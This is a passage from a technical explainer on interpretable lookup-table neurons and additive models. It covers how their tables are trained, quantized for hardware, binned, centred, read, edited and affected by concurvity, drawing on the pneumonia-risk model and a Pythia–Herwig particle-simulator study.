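Further sweeps bring the gaps closer to 0 and 2. Di Cecco measured the same problem on the house prices, using a small network for each input. Networks trained separately and then combined had an error of 0.499. Backfitting reduced this to 0.380 within 40 sweeps. Training all the networks together gave 0.388, which is the same within the noise.

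Backfitting works because refitting one table doesn't change the others. When Di Cecco made all the inputs share one network, each refit also changed the curves for the other inputs, and after about 15 sweeps the error rose sharply. Predicting yes-or-no outcomes requires an extended version of backfitting called local scoring.

Plain bin averages are as noisy as table entries learned by gradient descent, since a bin with three examples gets the average of only three numbers. Statisticians therefore usually fit a smooth curve in step 3, and that curve determines the shape of the result.

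### Smooth curves turned into tables

KANs usually learn splines, which are curves made of polynomial pieces joined at points called knots. Calculating a spline is slow, so engineers often store its values in a table after training.

Hoang and colleagues prepare for this conversion during training. They round each layer's sums as well as the inputs, a step called quantization. Rounding has no useful slope for gradient descent, so the training program treats its slope as 1. The program also prunes the network by removing curves with little effect. It squares a curve's spline values at all the rounded input levels, adds up the squares and takes the square root. If the result is below a threshold, the curve goes. The threshold rises gradually so that pruning doesn't disrupt training. Finally, the program turns the remaining curves into tables. The rounding and pruning cost little accuracy on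 most tasks:

| Task | Entries per first-layer table | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two half-moons of points | 64 | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| Wine classes | 64 | 98.1% | 98.2% |
| Bean varieties | 64 | 92.2% | 92.1% |
| Particle sprays, harder data | 256 | 75.1% | 75.1% |
| Particle sprays, easier data | 64 | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| Handwritten digits | 2 | 97.9% | 96.3% |

The digit network lost the most. Hoang and colleagues explain that tasks with so many inputs need aggressive pruning to fit on the chip. Each pixel is either black or white, so the digit network's first-layer tables have only two entries each and can do no more than ordinary weights.

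On the bean task, the tables used 402 lookup circuits and took 7.1 nanoseconds per prediction, while an earlier chip design for KANs used about 1.68 million circuits and took 18,960 nanoseconds to reach the same 92% accuracy. In the HalfCheetah running task, the 8-bit controller got a higher reward than its unrounded version, 2,762 against 2,339. Hoang and colleagues suggest that rounding may have reduced overfitting.

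*HGQ-LUT* (Sun, Que and colleagues, 2026) trains each per-input table as a tiny network with one input and one hidden layer, then lists the network's output for every input level. Graphics processors can run all these networks in parallel. A batch of 16,600 examples from the easier particle data took 0.83 milliseconds, compared with 112 for the method of Hoang and colleagues and 0.41 for an ordinary network. At 76.0% accuracy, the two table designs needed about the same number of circuits, 1,293 and 1,232. Training also sets the number of bits for each table, so one input's table may have 64 entries and another's four. Tables with zero bits are removed. *LEAF* (2026) uses the same kind of table in the attention layers of transformers, the networks behind language models.

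*LUT-KAN* (Kuznetsov, 2026) converts trained KANs into lookup tables for ordinary processors. It samples each curve at 16 to 128 points per segment between neighbouring knots and stores each sample as an 8-bit number. To look up an input, it interpolates between two neighbouring samples. In tests on layers with random, untrained curves, the average error was 0.00016 with 64 samples per segment, and the tables ran about 12 times as fast as splines in NumPy and about 10 times as fast with the Numba compiler.

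Kuznetsov also converted one trained network that detects denial-of-service attacks. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.9900 to 0.9898, but the network grew from 0.2 to 2.3 megabytes because each of its 3,024 curves originally had only about 17 parameters.

Larger networks make such storage harder. *KANtize* (Errabii, Sentieys and Traiola, 2026) compares tables of whole curves with tables of basis functions, the standard bumps that a spline adds up in different proportions. Whole-curve tables suit small models, but every connection needs its own. Tables of basis functions can serve many curves, with a few learned coefficients for each. In most of the models tested, the coefficients needed at least 5 bits, while the basis-function values needed only 3. With basis-function tables, however, a reader has to calculate each curve from its coefficients before inspecting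 it.

### Whether the deployed table is the one a reader sees

Gradient descent, boosting and backfitting with bin averages produce the table entries directly, so a reader can inspect the exact numbers the neuron uses. When a curve is fitted first and then tabulated, the reader has to look at the table to see those numbers, because the curve may not match it exactly.

In the design of Hoang and colleagues, the tables contain every response the chip can give. The original spline also shows values between the input levels, but the chip never calculates them. The chip also rounds and clips each sum, so a node's output can differ slightly from the sum of its table entries. Tables can be compressed without changing the function. *Lossless Compression of Lookup Tables for Hardware Applications* splits tables of 4,096 entries into shared base values and small offsets, from which the chip recovers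 every original entry. For two KANs, this raised the throughput per lookup circuit by an average of 1.87 times.

Kuznetsov's tables only approximate the trained curves, and the published formulas add a small shift. With 64 samples per segment, the samples are 1/64 of a segment apart, but the lookup formula uses a spacing of 1/63. It therefore returns the curve's value at an input that is too small by up to one sample spacing. This may explain why doubling the number of samples only halves the error, whereas linear interpolation of a smooth curve should cut it to about a quarter.

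A program can also display a different model from the one it uses. In an example from *Agentic-imodels* (2026), which describes interpretable models from an automated research project, the printed equation gives one input a constant slope of 1.54. A hidden EBM makes the predictions, and its response to that input has a threshold. A reader can check for such a mismatch by adding the printed entries for a few examples and comparing the totals with the program's scores.

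### Number and placement of bins

Narrower bins make the entries noisier, because each one depends on fewer examples. Suppose 10,000 examples are spread evenly over the bins and 10% of them are "yes". The standard error of an entry, in log-odds, is roughly 1/√(n × 0.1 × 0.9), where n is the number of examples in the bin:

| Bins | Examples per bin | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.11 |
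| 100 | 100 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.05 |

With 100 bins, neighbouring entries can easily differ by half a point by chance. The typical sign of too many bins is a zigzag that changes when the program trains again on a different sample. If the zigzag stays the same, more data won't necessarily smooth it, because it may have another cause. Di Cecco notes that an additive model can develop very rough curves when it approximates interactions.

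Using too few bins can hide a change of direction in the response. If one bin covers all temperatures below 37.5 °C, the many normal readings outweigh the few very low ones, and the table no longer shows the risk of hypothermia. The problem is still visible in the errors within the bin, where the predicted risk is too low for cold patients and slightly too high for the rest.

Bins with equal numbers of examples can cause the same problem. If 2% of patients are below 36 °C and there are ten such bins, the lowest bin also includes the 8% with the next-lowest temperatures. Evenly spaced bins can separate the extremes, but one outlier can stretch the range so far that nearly all the data fall into one or two bins.

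### Smoothing and monotonicity

Smoothing makes neighbouring entries more alike. For spline-based GAMs, *Genetic Generalized Additive Models* (2026) names two settings that control smoothing: the number of basis functions, which limits how much a curve can bend, and the strength of a smoothing penalty. One model in *Agentic-imodels* smooths its shapes after boosting, in three passes that each mix values in the proportions 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

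Smoothing can also remove real effects. The temperature table in the patient example has the entries 0.8, −0.4, 0.2 and 0.9. If each new entry is 60% of the old one plus 20% of each neighbour, one pass raises the entry for normal temperatures from −0.4 to −0.04, removing most of the dip. With a hundred narrow bins, the same pass would hardly affect a dip this wide. Signs of excessive smoothing include rounded-off thresholds and errors clustered on either side of them.

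In *Agentic-imodels*, smoothing makes more shapes straight enough for the program to show them as linear terms. A later version shows a shape as a straight line if the line accounts for more than 70% of the shape's variation, so a reader may see a straight line where the model has a bend. *BAM* (2026) restricts each shape to a compact formula from the start, because free-form shapes can be hard to interpret on their own. The formula is easier to describe, but it must suit the data.

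A monotonicity constraint allows a table only to rise or only to fall. This helps when experts know the direction of an effect and the data are noisy. One way to apply it is to average neighbouring entries that are in the wrong order. If the temperature table can only rise and all its bins contain the same number of patients, the entries become 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9. The table now gives hypothermia the same score as a normal temperature. A long flat stretch like this can mean the constraint is overriding the data, so it is worth comparing the table with an unconstrained one.

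When a model chooses between several classes, the probability of a class can fall even as its table rises. Suppose increasing an input adds 1 to the score for class A and 2 to the score for class B. In a choice between A and B, the probability of A then falls. *ParamBoost* (2026) attributes this observation to Zhang, Tan and colleagues, and avoids the problem by letting such an input affect the score of only one class.

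### Removing tables

A model with fewer tables is easier to read, and Hoang and colleagues found that the hardware it needs falls roughly in proportion to the number of tables. Too little pruning leaves many nearly flat tables to look through, but too much lowers accuracy or results in a correlated input's table including the effect of the removed input.

The pruning measure that Hoang and colleagues use counts all input levels equally, however rarely they occur, so a curve can be kept because it is large where there are no data. A large constant curve can also be kept, although it only acts as a bias. Centring each table and measuring its size over the training data would avoid both problems.

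### Bins with few or no data

The training method determines what an empty bin contains:

| Method | Entry in an empty bin |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Its starting value |
| Boosting | Usually the value of a neighbouring bin |
| Backfitting with bin averages | Undefined, so the program must choose a value |
| Tabulated curves | Whatever value the curve takes there |

Where training examples are scarce, boosted tables tend to look flat. This is a cautious estimate, but readers can mistake it for evidence that the effect has levelled off. Splines and small networks can instead rise or fall steeply there without any evidence. A large swing at the end of a table, where the bins contain almost no examples, is a typical sign of values that the data don't support.

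On the house-price data, Di Cecco found that boosted trees, backfitting and two kinds of jointly trained network produced similar shapes where data were plentiful, but disagreed where data were sparse, such as for areas with an unusually high average number of rooms. If two methods disagree where there are many examples, at least one of the models hasn't finished training.

Tables also need a rule for inputs outside their range. Hoang and colleagues use the entry at the nearest edge. Sun and colleagues let inputs wrap around, because clipping them would require extra circuits. If a table covers −2 to 2, an input of 2.1 wraps around to the entry for −1.9, so an unusually high input gets the response for a very low one.

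The way a program handles inputs exactly at the edge of the range can also affect the error. In one of Kuznetsov's tests, about 10% of the inputs lay exactly on the upper limit because an earlier step had clipped them. The average error for these inputs was 0.025 when the program counted the limit as outside the range and switched off the spline there, but 0.0003 when it used the value at the edge.

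### Missing values

A missing value can be informative. For example, doctors may skip a test because a patient seems healthy or is too ill for it. If missing values have their own bin, the table can show their effect separately.

Many programs instead fill the gaps with a typical value. Kuznetsov's attack detector, for example, uses the column's median. The incomplete records then share a bin with records whose actual values are near the median, and a reader can't separate the two groups. An unexplained spike or dip at the median is a sign of this. Some datasets mark missing values with a code such as −1 or 999, which can look like a sudden jump at one end of the table.

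## Reading the tables of a single neuron

A reader who has a neuron's tables, and knows how the training data were spread over the bins, can work through five steps:

1. Centre each table, so that its entries show differences from the average.
2. Plot the entries together with the number of examples in each bin.
3. Look for thresholds, reversals and flat stretches.
4. Rank the inputs by how much they move the score.
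5. For a single prediction, list what each table contributes.

### Centring the tables

The sign of an uncentred entry means little, because constants can be moved between the tables and the bias without changing the neuron's output. Centring subtracts each table's average over the data from its entries and adds it to the bias.

Suppose that 50% of the patients behind the made-up age-and-temperature neuron were under 50, 30% were 50 to 70, and 20% were over 70. From the coldest bin to the hottest, the temperature shares were 5%, 70%, 20% and 5%. The two averages are:

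age: 0.5 × (−0.6) + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = −0.13

temperature: 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.7 × (−0.4) + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.9 = −0.155

The bias becomes −1.0 − 0.13 − 0.155 = −1.285, and the entries change as follows:

| Input | Bin | Share of patients | Original entry | Centred entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | under 50 | 0.50 | −0.6 | −0.47 |
| Age | 50 to 70 | 0.30 | +0.1 | +0.23 |
| Age | over 70 | 0.20 | +0.7 | +0.83 |
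| Temperature (°C) | below 36 | 0.05 | +0.8 | +0.955 |
| Temperature (°C) | 36 to 37.5 | 0.70 | −0.4 | −0.245 |
| Temperature (°C) | 37.5 to 39 | 0.20 | +0.2 | +0.355 |
| Temperature (°C) | above 39 | 0.05 | +0.9 | +1.055 |

A positive entry now means that the bin raises the score above the average for these patients. The gaps between entries stay the same, and so does every score.

Centred entries depend on the patients as well as on the neuron. On a ward where 80% of patients are over 70 and the rest are 50 to 70, the average age entry is 0.58, so the centred entry for patients over 70 is only +0.12, although each of them gets the same score as before.

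Agarwal and colleagues point out that removing a centred table does not bias the predictions. This holds exactly for scores, whose average stays at −1.285 whichever tables remain, but only approximately for probabilities, because the logistic function is curved. With both tables removed, the neuron gives every patient a probability of 0.217, while the full neuron's average probability is 0.235 if age and temperature are independent.

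### Thresholds, reversals and flat stretches

A plot of a table should also show where the data are. Agarwal and colleagues shade the background of each plot more darkly where there are more examples. They also train several models and overlay their curves so a reader can see where the models disagree.

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues predicted pneumonia patients' risk of death from 46 inputs, using data on 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. They built the model's tables by boosting and added ten pair tables, which each take two inputs together. They also trained 100 versions of the model on resampled data and drew error bars to show how much each table entry varied between versions.

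The age table is flat at about −0.27 up to the age of 50. It rises slowly until 66 and then quickly, crossing zero at about 70 and reaching +0.35 at 86. Three details interrupt this pattern:

- **A jump at 67.** The error bars are fairly narrow here, so the jump may be real. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement at about 65 changed patients' activity, insurance or willingness to seek care early.
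- **A jump at 86.** The error bars are wider. Doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, or the jump may be an artefact. Training on another sample would help to decide.
- **A fall after 100.** Few patients were over 95, and the error bars are wide enough to allow a constant risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect mild overfitting.

Some of the fine detail does carry information. When Caruana and colleagues replaced the continuous inputs with ranges chosen by medical experts, the AUC fell by about 0.01. The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

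A flat stretch may only reflect a lack of data. The table for heart rate is high at both extremes and flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute. Caruana and colleagues found no patient with a recorded rate in that range. The dataset used 0 for any normal or unmeasured rate, and 91% of patients had a 0.

### Ranking the inputs

The usual measure of an input's importance is its average absolute contribution. It ignores the signs of the centred entries and averages their sizes over the data. For age, this gives 0.5 × 0.47 + 0.3 × 0.23 + 0.2 × 0.83 = 0.47. Other measures use the range between the highest and lowest entries, or the largest contribution that any patient can receive:

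| Measure | Age | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute contribution | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Range | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Largest contribution | 0.83 | 1.06 |

Age matters more for a typical patient, since 70% of patients have a normal temperature and get only −0.245 from the temperature table, but temperature matters more for the few patients with extreme readings. An average can therefore understate the importance of an input that is rarely abnormal but decisive when it is. The range can overstate an input's importance, because one noisy entry in a nearly empty bin can inflate it.

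Caruana and colleagues also consider how much the AUC falls when a table is removed and how well the table predicts alone. They conclude that no single measure is best but a combination works well for sorting the tables. With fewer than about 50 tables, they prefer to keep an order that experts already know, such as one that groups all the laboratory tests together.

Ranking inputs one at a time can also misjudge the importance of a group of related inputs. In *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups*, Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025) measure a group's importance by adding its members' contributions for each example, then averaging the absolute values of those sums over all examples. In the patient example, age and temperature together score 0.53 if they are independent. This is less than the sum of their separate scores, 0.47 + 0.34 = 0.81, because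 their contributions often have opposite signs.

Bosschieter and colleagues tested the measure on artificial data. When two inputs were identical, an EBM split the effect evenly between them, so the pair was twice as important as either one. A reader who dropped low-ranked inputs one by one could therefore lose a strong signal. When two highly correlated inputs pushed the score in opposite directions, their contributions nearly cancelled, and the pair was less important than either input alone.

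### Explaining one prediction

For the 75-year-old with a temperature of 35.5 °C, the score is the bias plus two contributions:

−1.285 + 0.83 + 0.955 = 0.5

Centring leaves the score unchanged but makes the terms easier to interpret. Compared with the average for these patients, age adds 0.83 and temperature adds 0.955.

Such lists make even very large models usable. Caruana and colleagues trained a second model, with 3,956 inputs, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The model had more than 4,000 tables, too many for anyone to read, so they sorted the contributions for one patient at a time. Two patients had a predicted probability of about 0.93. The largest contributions for one came from frequent hospital stays, including 19 in the past year, while those for the other came from six drugs, several of them for treating cancer or suppressing the immune system.

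The six drug contributions add up to 1.54. Caruana and colleagues equate this with a tripling of the odds, but e^1.54 is about 4.7.

Contributions don't add up on the probability scale. In the patient example, the bias alone gives a probability of 0.22. Adding only the age contribution raises it by 0.17, and adding only the temperature contribution raises it by 0.20. Adding both raises it by 0.41, which is more than the sum of 0.37. The odds are easier to describe because each contribution multiplies them by a fixed factor, here 2.3 for age and 2.6 for temperature.

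### The link to Shapley values

Many analysts explain opaque models with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. For a prediction, the players are the inputs. The method reveals the inputs one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected output, and averages these changes over every possible order. In a general model this takes a lot of computation, because the effect of revealing an input depends on which others are already known.

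In a table neuron, the order doesn't matter if the method fills in the unknown inputs with values drawn from the whole dataset, whatever the known inputs are. Before age is known, the age table adds its average entry to the expected score. Once age is known, the table adds the patient's own entry. The change is the entry minus the average, which is the centred entry, in every order. Shapley values calculated this way are called interventional, and for a table neuron's score they equal the contributions listed above.

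In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) proved that this equality holds even when the inputs are correlated. They also used a standard program to estimate Shapley values for a trained GAM. For the input they plotted, the estimates lay almost exactly on the model's own curve.

The equality can fail for *observational* Shapley values, which fill in the unknown inputs using only records that match the known ones. In the earlier backfitting example, the outcome is 2 when input A is 1 and 0 otherwise, and input B has no effect but equals A in 80% of cases. When both inputs are 1, the interventional values are 1 for A and 0 for B. The observational values are 0.7 and 0.3, because knowing B makes it easier to guess A. *InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) describes the difference as one between the algebra of the model and the statistics of the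 data. A reader who wants to know what the neuron computes needs the interventional values.

### Questions that remain hard to compute

Reading a table is easy, but some questions concern many tables at once. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, worked out how difficult several such questions are for a computer. Most of them concern a decision, such as "yes" whenever the score is at least 0. When each input has a short list of possible values, as it does with bins, the results are:

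| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees this decision? | Easy |
| What is the smallest number of inputs that would have to change to reverse it? | Easy |
| What are the Shapley values of the score? | Easy |
| Does a given input ever affect the decision? | Hard (coNP-complete) |
| With some inputs fixed, what share of the remaining combinations gives the same decision? | Hard (#P-complete) |
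| What are the Shapley values of the decision? | Hard (#P-complete) |

"Easy" means the computing time grows moderately with the size of the model. For the hard questions, no method is fast in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

The easy questions about decisions can be answered from each table's extremes. The 75-year-old has a score of 0.5, so the decision is "yes". Changing age alone could lower the score by up to 1.3, and changing temperature alone could lower it by up to 1.2. Either change could reverse the decision, so reversing it requires changing only one input. To guarantee the decision, a program fixes the inputs with the largest possible drops first, until the others can no longer reverse it, which here means fixing both age and temperature.

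It is harder to tell whether an input ever affects the decision, because a table can change every score without changing any decision. Suppose the neuron had a third input with entries 0 and 0.05. None of the twelve scores in the example lies between −0.05 and 0, so this input could never turn a "no" into a "yes". Checking twelve scores is quick, but 30 inputs with four bins each have about 10^18 combinations.

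Counting questions become manageable when the table entries are rounded, as in scorecards with small whole numbers. If all 30 tables hold multiples of 0.1 between −2 and 2, there are only 1,201 possible totals. A program can count how many combinations reach each total by adding one table at a time, which takes about 144,000 steps. It can use the same tally to check whether an input can ever affect the decision.

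Bassan and colleagues also found that several of the easy questions become hard for additive models made of neural networks or boosted trees when the inputs aren't confined to a short list of values. One remedy they recommend is dividing inputs into bins, which a table neuron already does.

### A table is not an input's stand-alone effect

A table shows how the score changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed. This can differ from the input's stand-alone effect, which is the difference in average outcomes between its values, ignoring the other inputs. In the backfitting example, B has a stand-alone effect of 1.2, but its table in the fully fitted model is flat.

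A table can also be steep when average outcomes don't change with its input. Suppose risk rises with age, a drug lowers it, and older patients take more of the drug. The drug could then offset the effect of age, so that average outcomes are the same at every age.

A table therefore depends on which other inputs the model has. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing an input and retraining would change the tables of correlated inputs. If the correlation is strong enough, the data may not even determine which input's table should contain the effect, a problem known as concurvity.

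### Tables that compare two particle simulators

*Functional anatomy of Pythia—Herwig differences with Kolmogorov—Arnold networks* (Chattopadhyay, 2026) applies most of these steps to a physics problem. Pythia and Herwig are programs that simulate particle collisions, but model some parts of a collision differently. Chattopadhyay wanted to know which measurements reveal the difference.

Both programs started from the same simulated collisions and continued them in three configurations:

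- **Stage A** includes only the shower, in which the first particles radiate others.
- **Stage B** adds hadronization, in which these particles form composite ones.
- **Stage C** is the full simulation, which also includes the softer activity from the rest of the colliding protons.

Of 175,000 collisions, 11,086 produced usable jets (sprays of particles) from both programs at all three stages. Chattopadhyay used 8,833 of them for development and kept 2,253 for a final test. The eight inputs were four measurements of each of the two leading jets: the number of particles, the mass, how unevenly the particles share the momentum, and the width.

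At each stage, Chattopadhyay trained a KAN to distinguish Herwig's events from Pythia's. The network was a GAM because its eight inputs connected directly to its one output, a layout written as [8,1]. To export a table, Chattopadhyay's program varied one input across its range while holding the others at their averages, recorded the changes in the score and centred the result. Chattopadhyay trained the network five times with different random seeds and analysed each set of tables separately.

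A positive entry is evidence that the event came from Herwig. The data contained equal numbers of events from each program, so the score also estimates the logarithm of how many times more common an event is in Herwig than in Pythia.

To see what the additive form left out, Chattopadhyay also trained a deeper [8,4,1] network, whose four hidden nodes can combine inputs. These are the AUCs on events that the networks hadn't trained on:

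| Stage | Additive [8,1] | Deeper [8,4,1] | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: shower only | 0.9787 | 0.9924 | 0.0137 |
| B: with hadronization | 0.5933 | 0.5941 | 0.0008 |
| C: full simulation | 0.6061 | 0.6062 | 0.0001 |

At stages B and C, the additive network found nearly everything the deeper one did. The gap at stage A is small in absolute terms, but the deeper network reduced the share of wrongly ordered pairs of events from 2.1% to 0.8%, so combinations of inputs did matter there. Chattopadhyay adds that a small gap doesn't prove the true difference between the programs is additive. Other tests can look for interactions more directly.

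The eight tables can form 2^8 = 256 subsets, including the empty one. For each subset, Chattopadhyay added up only the chosen tables and measured the AUC, without retraining anything. Shapley values then divided the total AUC above 0.5 among the inputs. This took all 256 subsets because the AUC, unlike the score, isn't a sum of contributions. Grouped by type of measurement, the values were:

| Stage | Particle numbers | Masses | Momentum sharing and width |
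|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4050 | −0.0005 | 0.0751 |
| B | 0.0039 | 0.0498 | 0.0478 |
| C | 0.0365 | 0.0205 | 0.0554 |

In the tables for stage A, jets with few particles favour Herwig and jets with many favour Pythia, and many events support this pattern. It almost disappears at stage B, leaving smaller effects of mass and shape. At stage C the particle numbers matter again, in the same direction as at stage A, but the shape measurements contribute most.

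A reader needs the data counts to judge tables like the mass tables at stage A, whose largest entries lie where Pythia produced almost no events. Chattopadhyay exponentiated the entries of each table to get weights that should make Pythia's events resemble Herwig's. In a representative run, two events carried half the total weight for the leading jet's mass, and one event carried 87% for the second jet's. After Chattopadhyay removed the five most influential events for the leading jet's mass and retrained, the range of that table hardly changed, because the large weights moved to the next few events. Models trained with different seeds can all learn similar entries where data are this sparse, so similar tables don't show that there were enough data.

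Chattopadhyay also tested whether tables from stage A were still useful at later stages. Weights from the table for the leading jet's particle number reduced the AUC between the two programs from 0.594 to 0.513 at stage B and from 0.607 to 0.546 at stage C. The reduction was somewhat smaller on held-out collisions. The shape tables from stage A didn't help, although shape was important at both later stages, so an input can matter at two stages and still need a different table at each.

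The network fitted all eight tables together, so a single table's weights are not the ratio of a value's frequencies in the two programs. Finding out whether one table is useful alone therefore requires a separate test, such as this reweighting.

### Why asthma appeared to lower risk

The asthma rule mentioned earlier comes from the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues. The model's entry for asthma was negative, so it predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma than for otherwise similar patients.

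The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But the model was meant to help decide whom to admit, and it could have led hospitals to send these patients home when their risk was low because of the hospital care.

Researchers had seen the same pattern in the 1990s, in a project to predict pneumonia risk. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but a program that learned readable rules from the data had produced the rule that asthma lowers risk. The researchers assumed the networks had learned it too. They could have corrected for asthma, but they couldn't find out what else might need correcting. They therefore chose logistic regression, where they could change the weight for asthma directly.

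The additive model made this compromise mostly unnecessary. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, an opaque combination of many decision trees. In its tables, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower risk, two patterns that the earlier project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but they didn't confirm it. Confirming it would take people who know how the hospital treats its patients, since the tables alone can't explain the patterns.

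### Editing a table

Caruana and colleagues describe two ways to repair the asthma table. An expert can set its entries to zero, so that asthma no longer affects the score, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. No other table has to change. Deleting the asthma input and retraining is riskier, because retraining could move part of the effect into the tables of correlated inputs, such as wheezing.

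*GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) introduced a program that lets doctors and data scientists edit tables in a web browser. They can drag entries up or down, draw a straight line between two points, or force part of a table to rise steadily. The program recalculates accuracy after each edit and records every change so users can undo it.

In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) later edited the pneumonia model with a doctor. They removed the effect of asthma, smoothed the jump at age 86 by drawing a straight line between ages 81 and 87, and raised the entries for patients over 100 to the level of those for slightly younger patients.

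The edit for patients over 100 lowered overall accuracy by only 0.0004, but it affected just 28 of the 5,000 patients in the sample, and the predictions for two of them changed from correct to incorrect. The affected patients were also disproportionately women. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend measuring accuracy among the affected patients as well as overall.

Accuracy on the test data can't show whether an edit is right, because those data come from the same hospitals as the training data, and their patients with asthma also received intensive care. A correct repair of the asthma table may well lower the measured accuracy. The justification for the repair comes from medical knowledge of what would happen without that care.

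A doctor on the team also edited a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The temperature table had a peak in risk at about 96 °F (35.6 °C), although there is no medical reason for 96 °F to be more dangerous than 95 °F. The doctor replaced the peak with a straight line. The doctor also flattened a dip in risk between 103 and 104 °F, which may have arisen because doctors first waited to see whether drugs would bring the fever down.

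In the table for breathing rate, the doctor forced the risk to rise steadily above the normal range but rejected a straight line. A line would have removed a plateau at moderately raised rates, which are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis who probably don't need treatment for sepsis. The doctor also preferred false alarms to missed cases, which would be wrong for a test where false alarms do more harm.

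People who edit models don't always agree on what needs fixing. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try the program on a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay a loan. One table gave lower scores to people with almost no debt than to people with a little. Five of the seven found this plausible, since people without debt may have little experience with loans. Two of those five raised the scores anyway, one to avoid punishing people for having no debt. Another kept the pattern, and another wanted to ask finance experts first.

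The participants also disagreed about editing. One thought it was more objective to retrain a model until it learned the expected pattern, and another worried that anyone could add whatever relationship they wanted. But most already changed their models in less direct ways, such as removing inputs with implausible tables. Some had to make such changes because American lenders must explain their decisions to applicants. Wang and colleagues call for guidelines on responsible editing and note that their program's warnings can't prevent users from adding a harmful bias.

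## Correlated inputs and tables that are not unique

Centring determines the constant in each table but not the table's shape. When two inputs rise and fall together, the training data show only their combined effect, so many pairs of tables can reproduce it.

### Two inputs that are always equal

Suppose a neuron reads two thermometers, and each has a table with a "low" bin and a "high" bin. The thermometers always agreed in the training data, and half of the readings were low. The bias is 0, and the best score is +1 when both are low and −1 when both are high. All three of these pairs of tables achieve that:

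| First table (low, high) | Second table (low, high) | Both low | Both high | First low, second high | First high, second low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1 | 0, 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| +0.5, −0.5 | +0.5, −0.5 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| +3, −3 | −2, +2 | +1 | −1 | +5 | −5 |

Every table is already centred. The top row suggests that only the first thermometer matters, the middle row that both matter equally, and the bottom row that they have opposite effects. No training example can show which interpretation is right, because the rows produce different scores only when the thermometers give different readings. If one thermometer breaks, the same patient could get a score of +1, 0 or +5, depending on the row.

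The training method determines which pair of tables a reader sees. Gradient descent adds the same amount to both selected entries at every step, so the difference between the two tables never changes. If all entries start at zero, the two tables share the effect equally. If the first table starts at +2.5 and −2.5 and the second at −2.5 and +2.5, training ends with the bottom row. A boosting program that always picks the most useful input and breaks ties in favour of the first produces the top row.

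Inputs that are nearly equal cause a milder version of the problem. If two evenly split yes-or-no inputs agree in 99% of 10,000 examples, only 100 examples can separate their effects. When the neuron predicts a number, the standard error of the gap between the two entries in each table is about five times as large as for independent inputs. With 80% agreement, it is only 1.25 times as large.

### Defining and measuring concurvity

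The thermometers are an extreme case of concurvity. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, define perfect concurvity as the case where some one-input functions g₁ to g_d and a constant c, not all zero, satisfy

c + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_d(x_d) = 0

for every training example. Adding any multiple of these functions to the tables, and the same multiple of c to the bias, leaves every training score unchanged. For the thermometers, g₁ is (+1, −1) and g₂ is (−1, +1). More often the sum is only close to zero, and the data then determine the tables weakly.

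Checking the correlations between the raw inputs isn't enough to show that the tables are unique. In one example from Siems and colleagues, the first input follows a bell curve around zero and the second is its absolute value. The two inputs are uncorrelated, but a V-shaped table for the first can give the same output as a straight-line table for the second.

More flexible tables make concurvity more likely. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a flexible function of one input can match a function of another at every point of a limited training sample. The training error may then stabilize even though the separate effects have not. More data can resolve this, but more flexible models need more data.

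To measure concurvity in a fitted model, Siems and colleagues calculate the correlation between the contributions of each pair of tables over the data. They average the absolute values over all pairs, which gives a number between 0 and 1. This number is easy to compute but can mislead in several ways:

- It describes the fitted tables rather than the data. The top row of the thermometer example scores 0 if a flat table counts as uncorrelated, and the other two rows score 1, but all three are equally arbitrary.
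- The average can hide a single bad pair. Ten inputs form 45 pairs, so one perfectly correlated pair adds only 0.02.
- Pairwise correlations can be low even when concurvity is perfect. If one input is the sum of ten independent inputs with equal variances, its correlation with each of them is only 0.32.

A stricter test is to fit one table's contributions with a sum of tables on all the other inputs. The closer the fit, the less the data determine that table.

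### Penalizing concurvity

Siems and colleagues also used their measure as a penalty during training, multiplying it by a strength setting and adding it to the prediction error. They tested this on neural additive models, but the method can be applied to any additive model trained by gradient descent, including one with tables.

The first experiment used artificial data in which the outcome equals the first of two inputs and the second has no effect. When the inputs were identical, models without the penalty used both, while penalized models selected only one, which was equally likely to be either one. With a correlation of 0.9, penalized models selected the right input more often. With independent inputs, the penalty changed almost nothing.

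The real data were six standard datasets: house prices in Boston and California, incomes from the US census, and three sets of hospital records. Siems and colleagues tried 50 penalty strengths on each, with ten random starts per strength. Mild and moderate penalties reduced concurvity on all six with a small loss of accuracy, though the census model had little concurvity to begin with.

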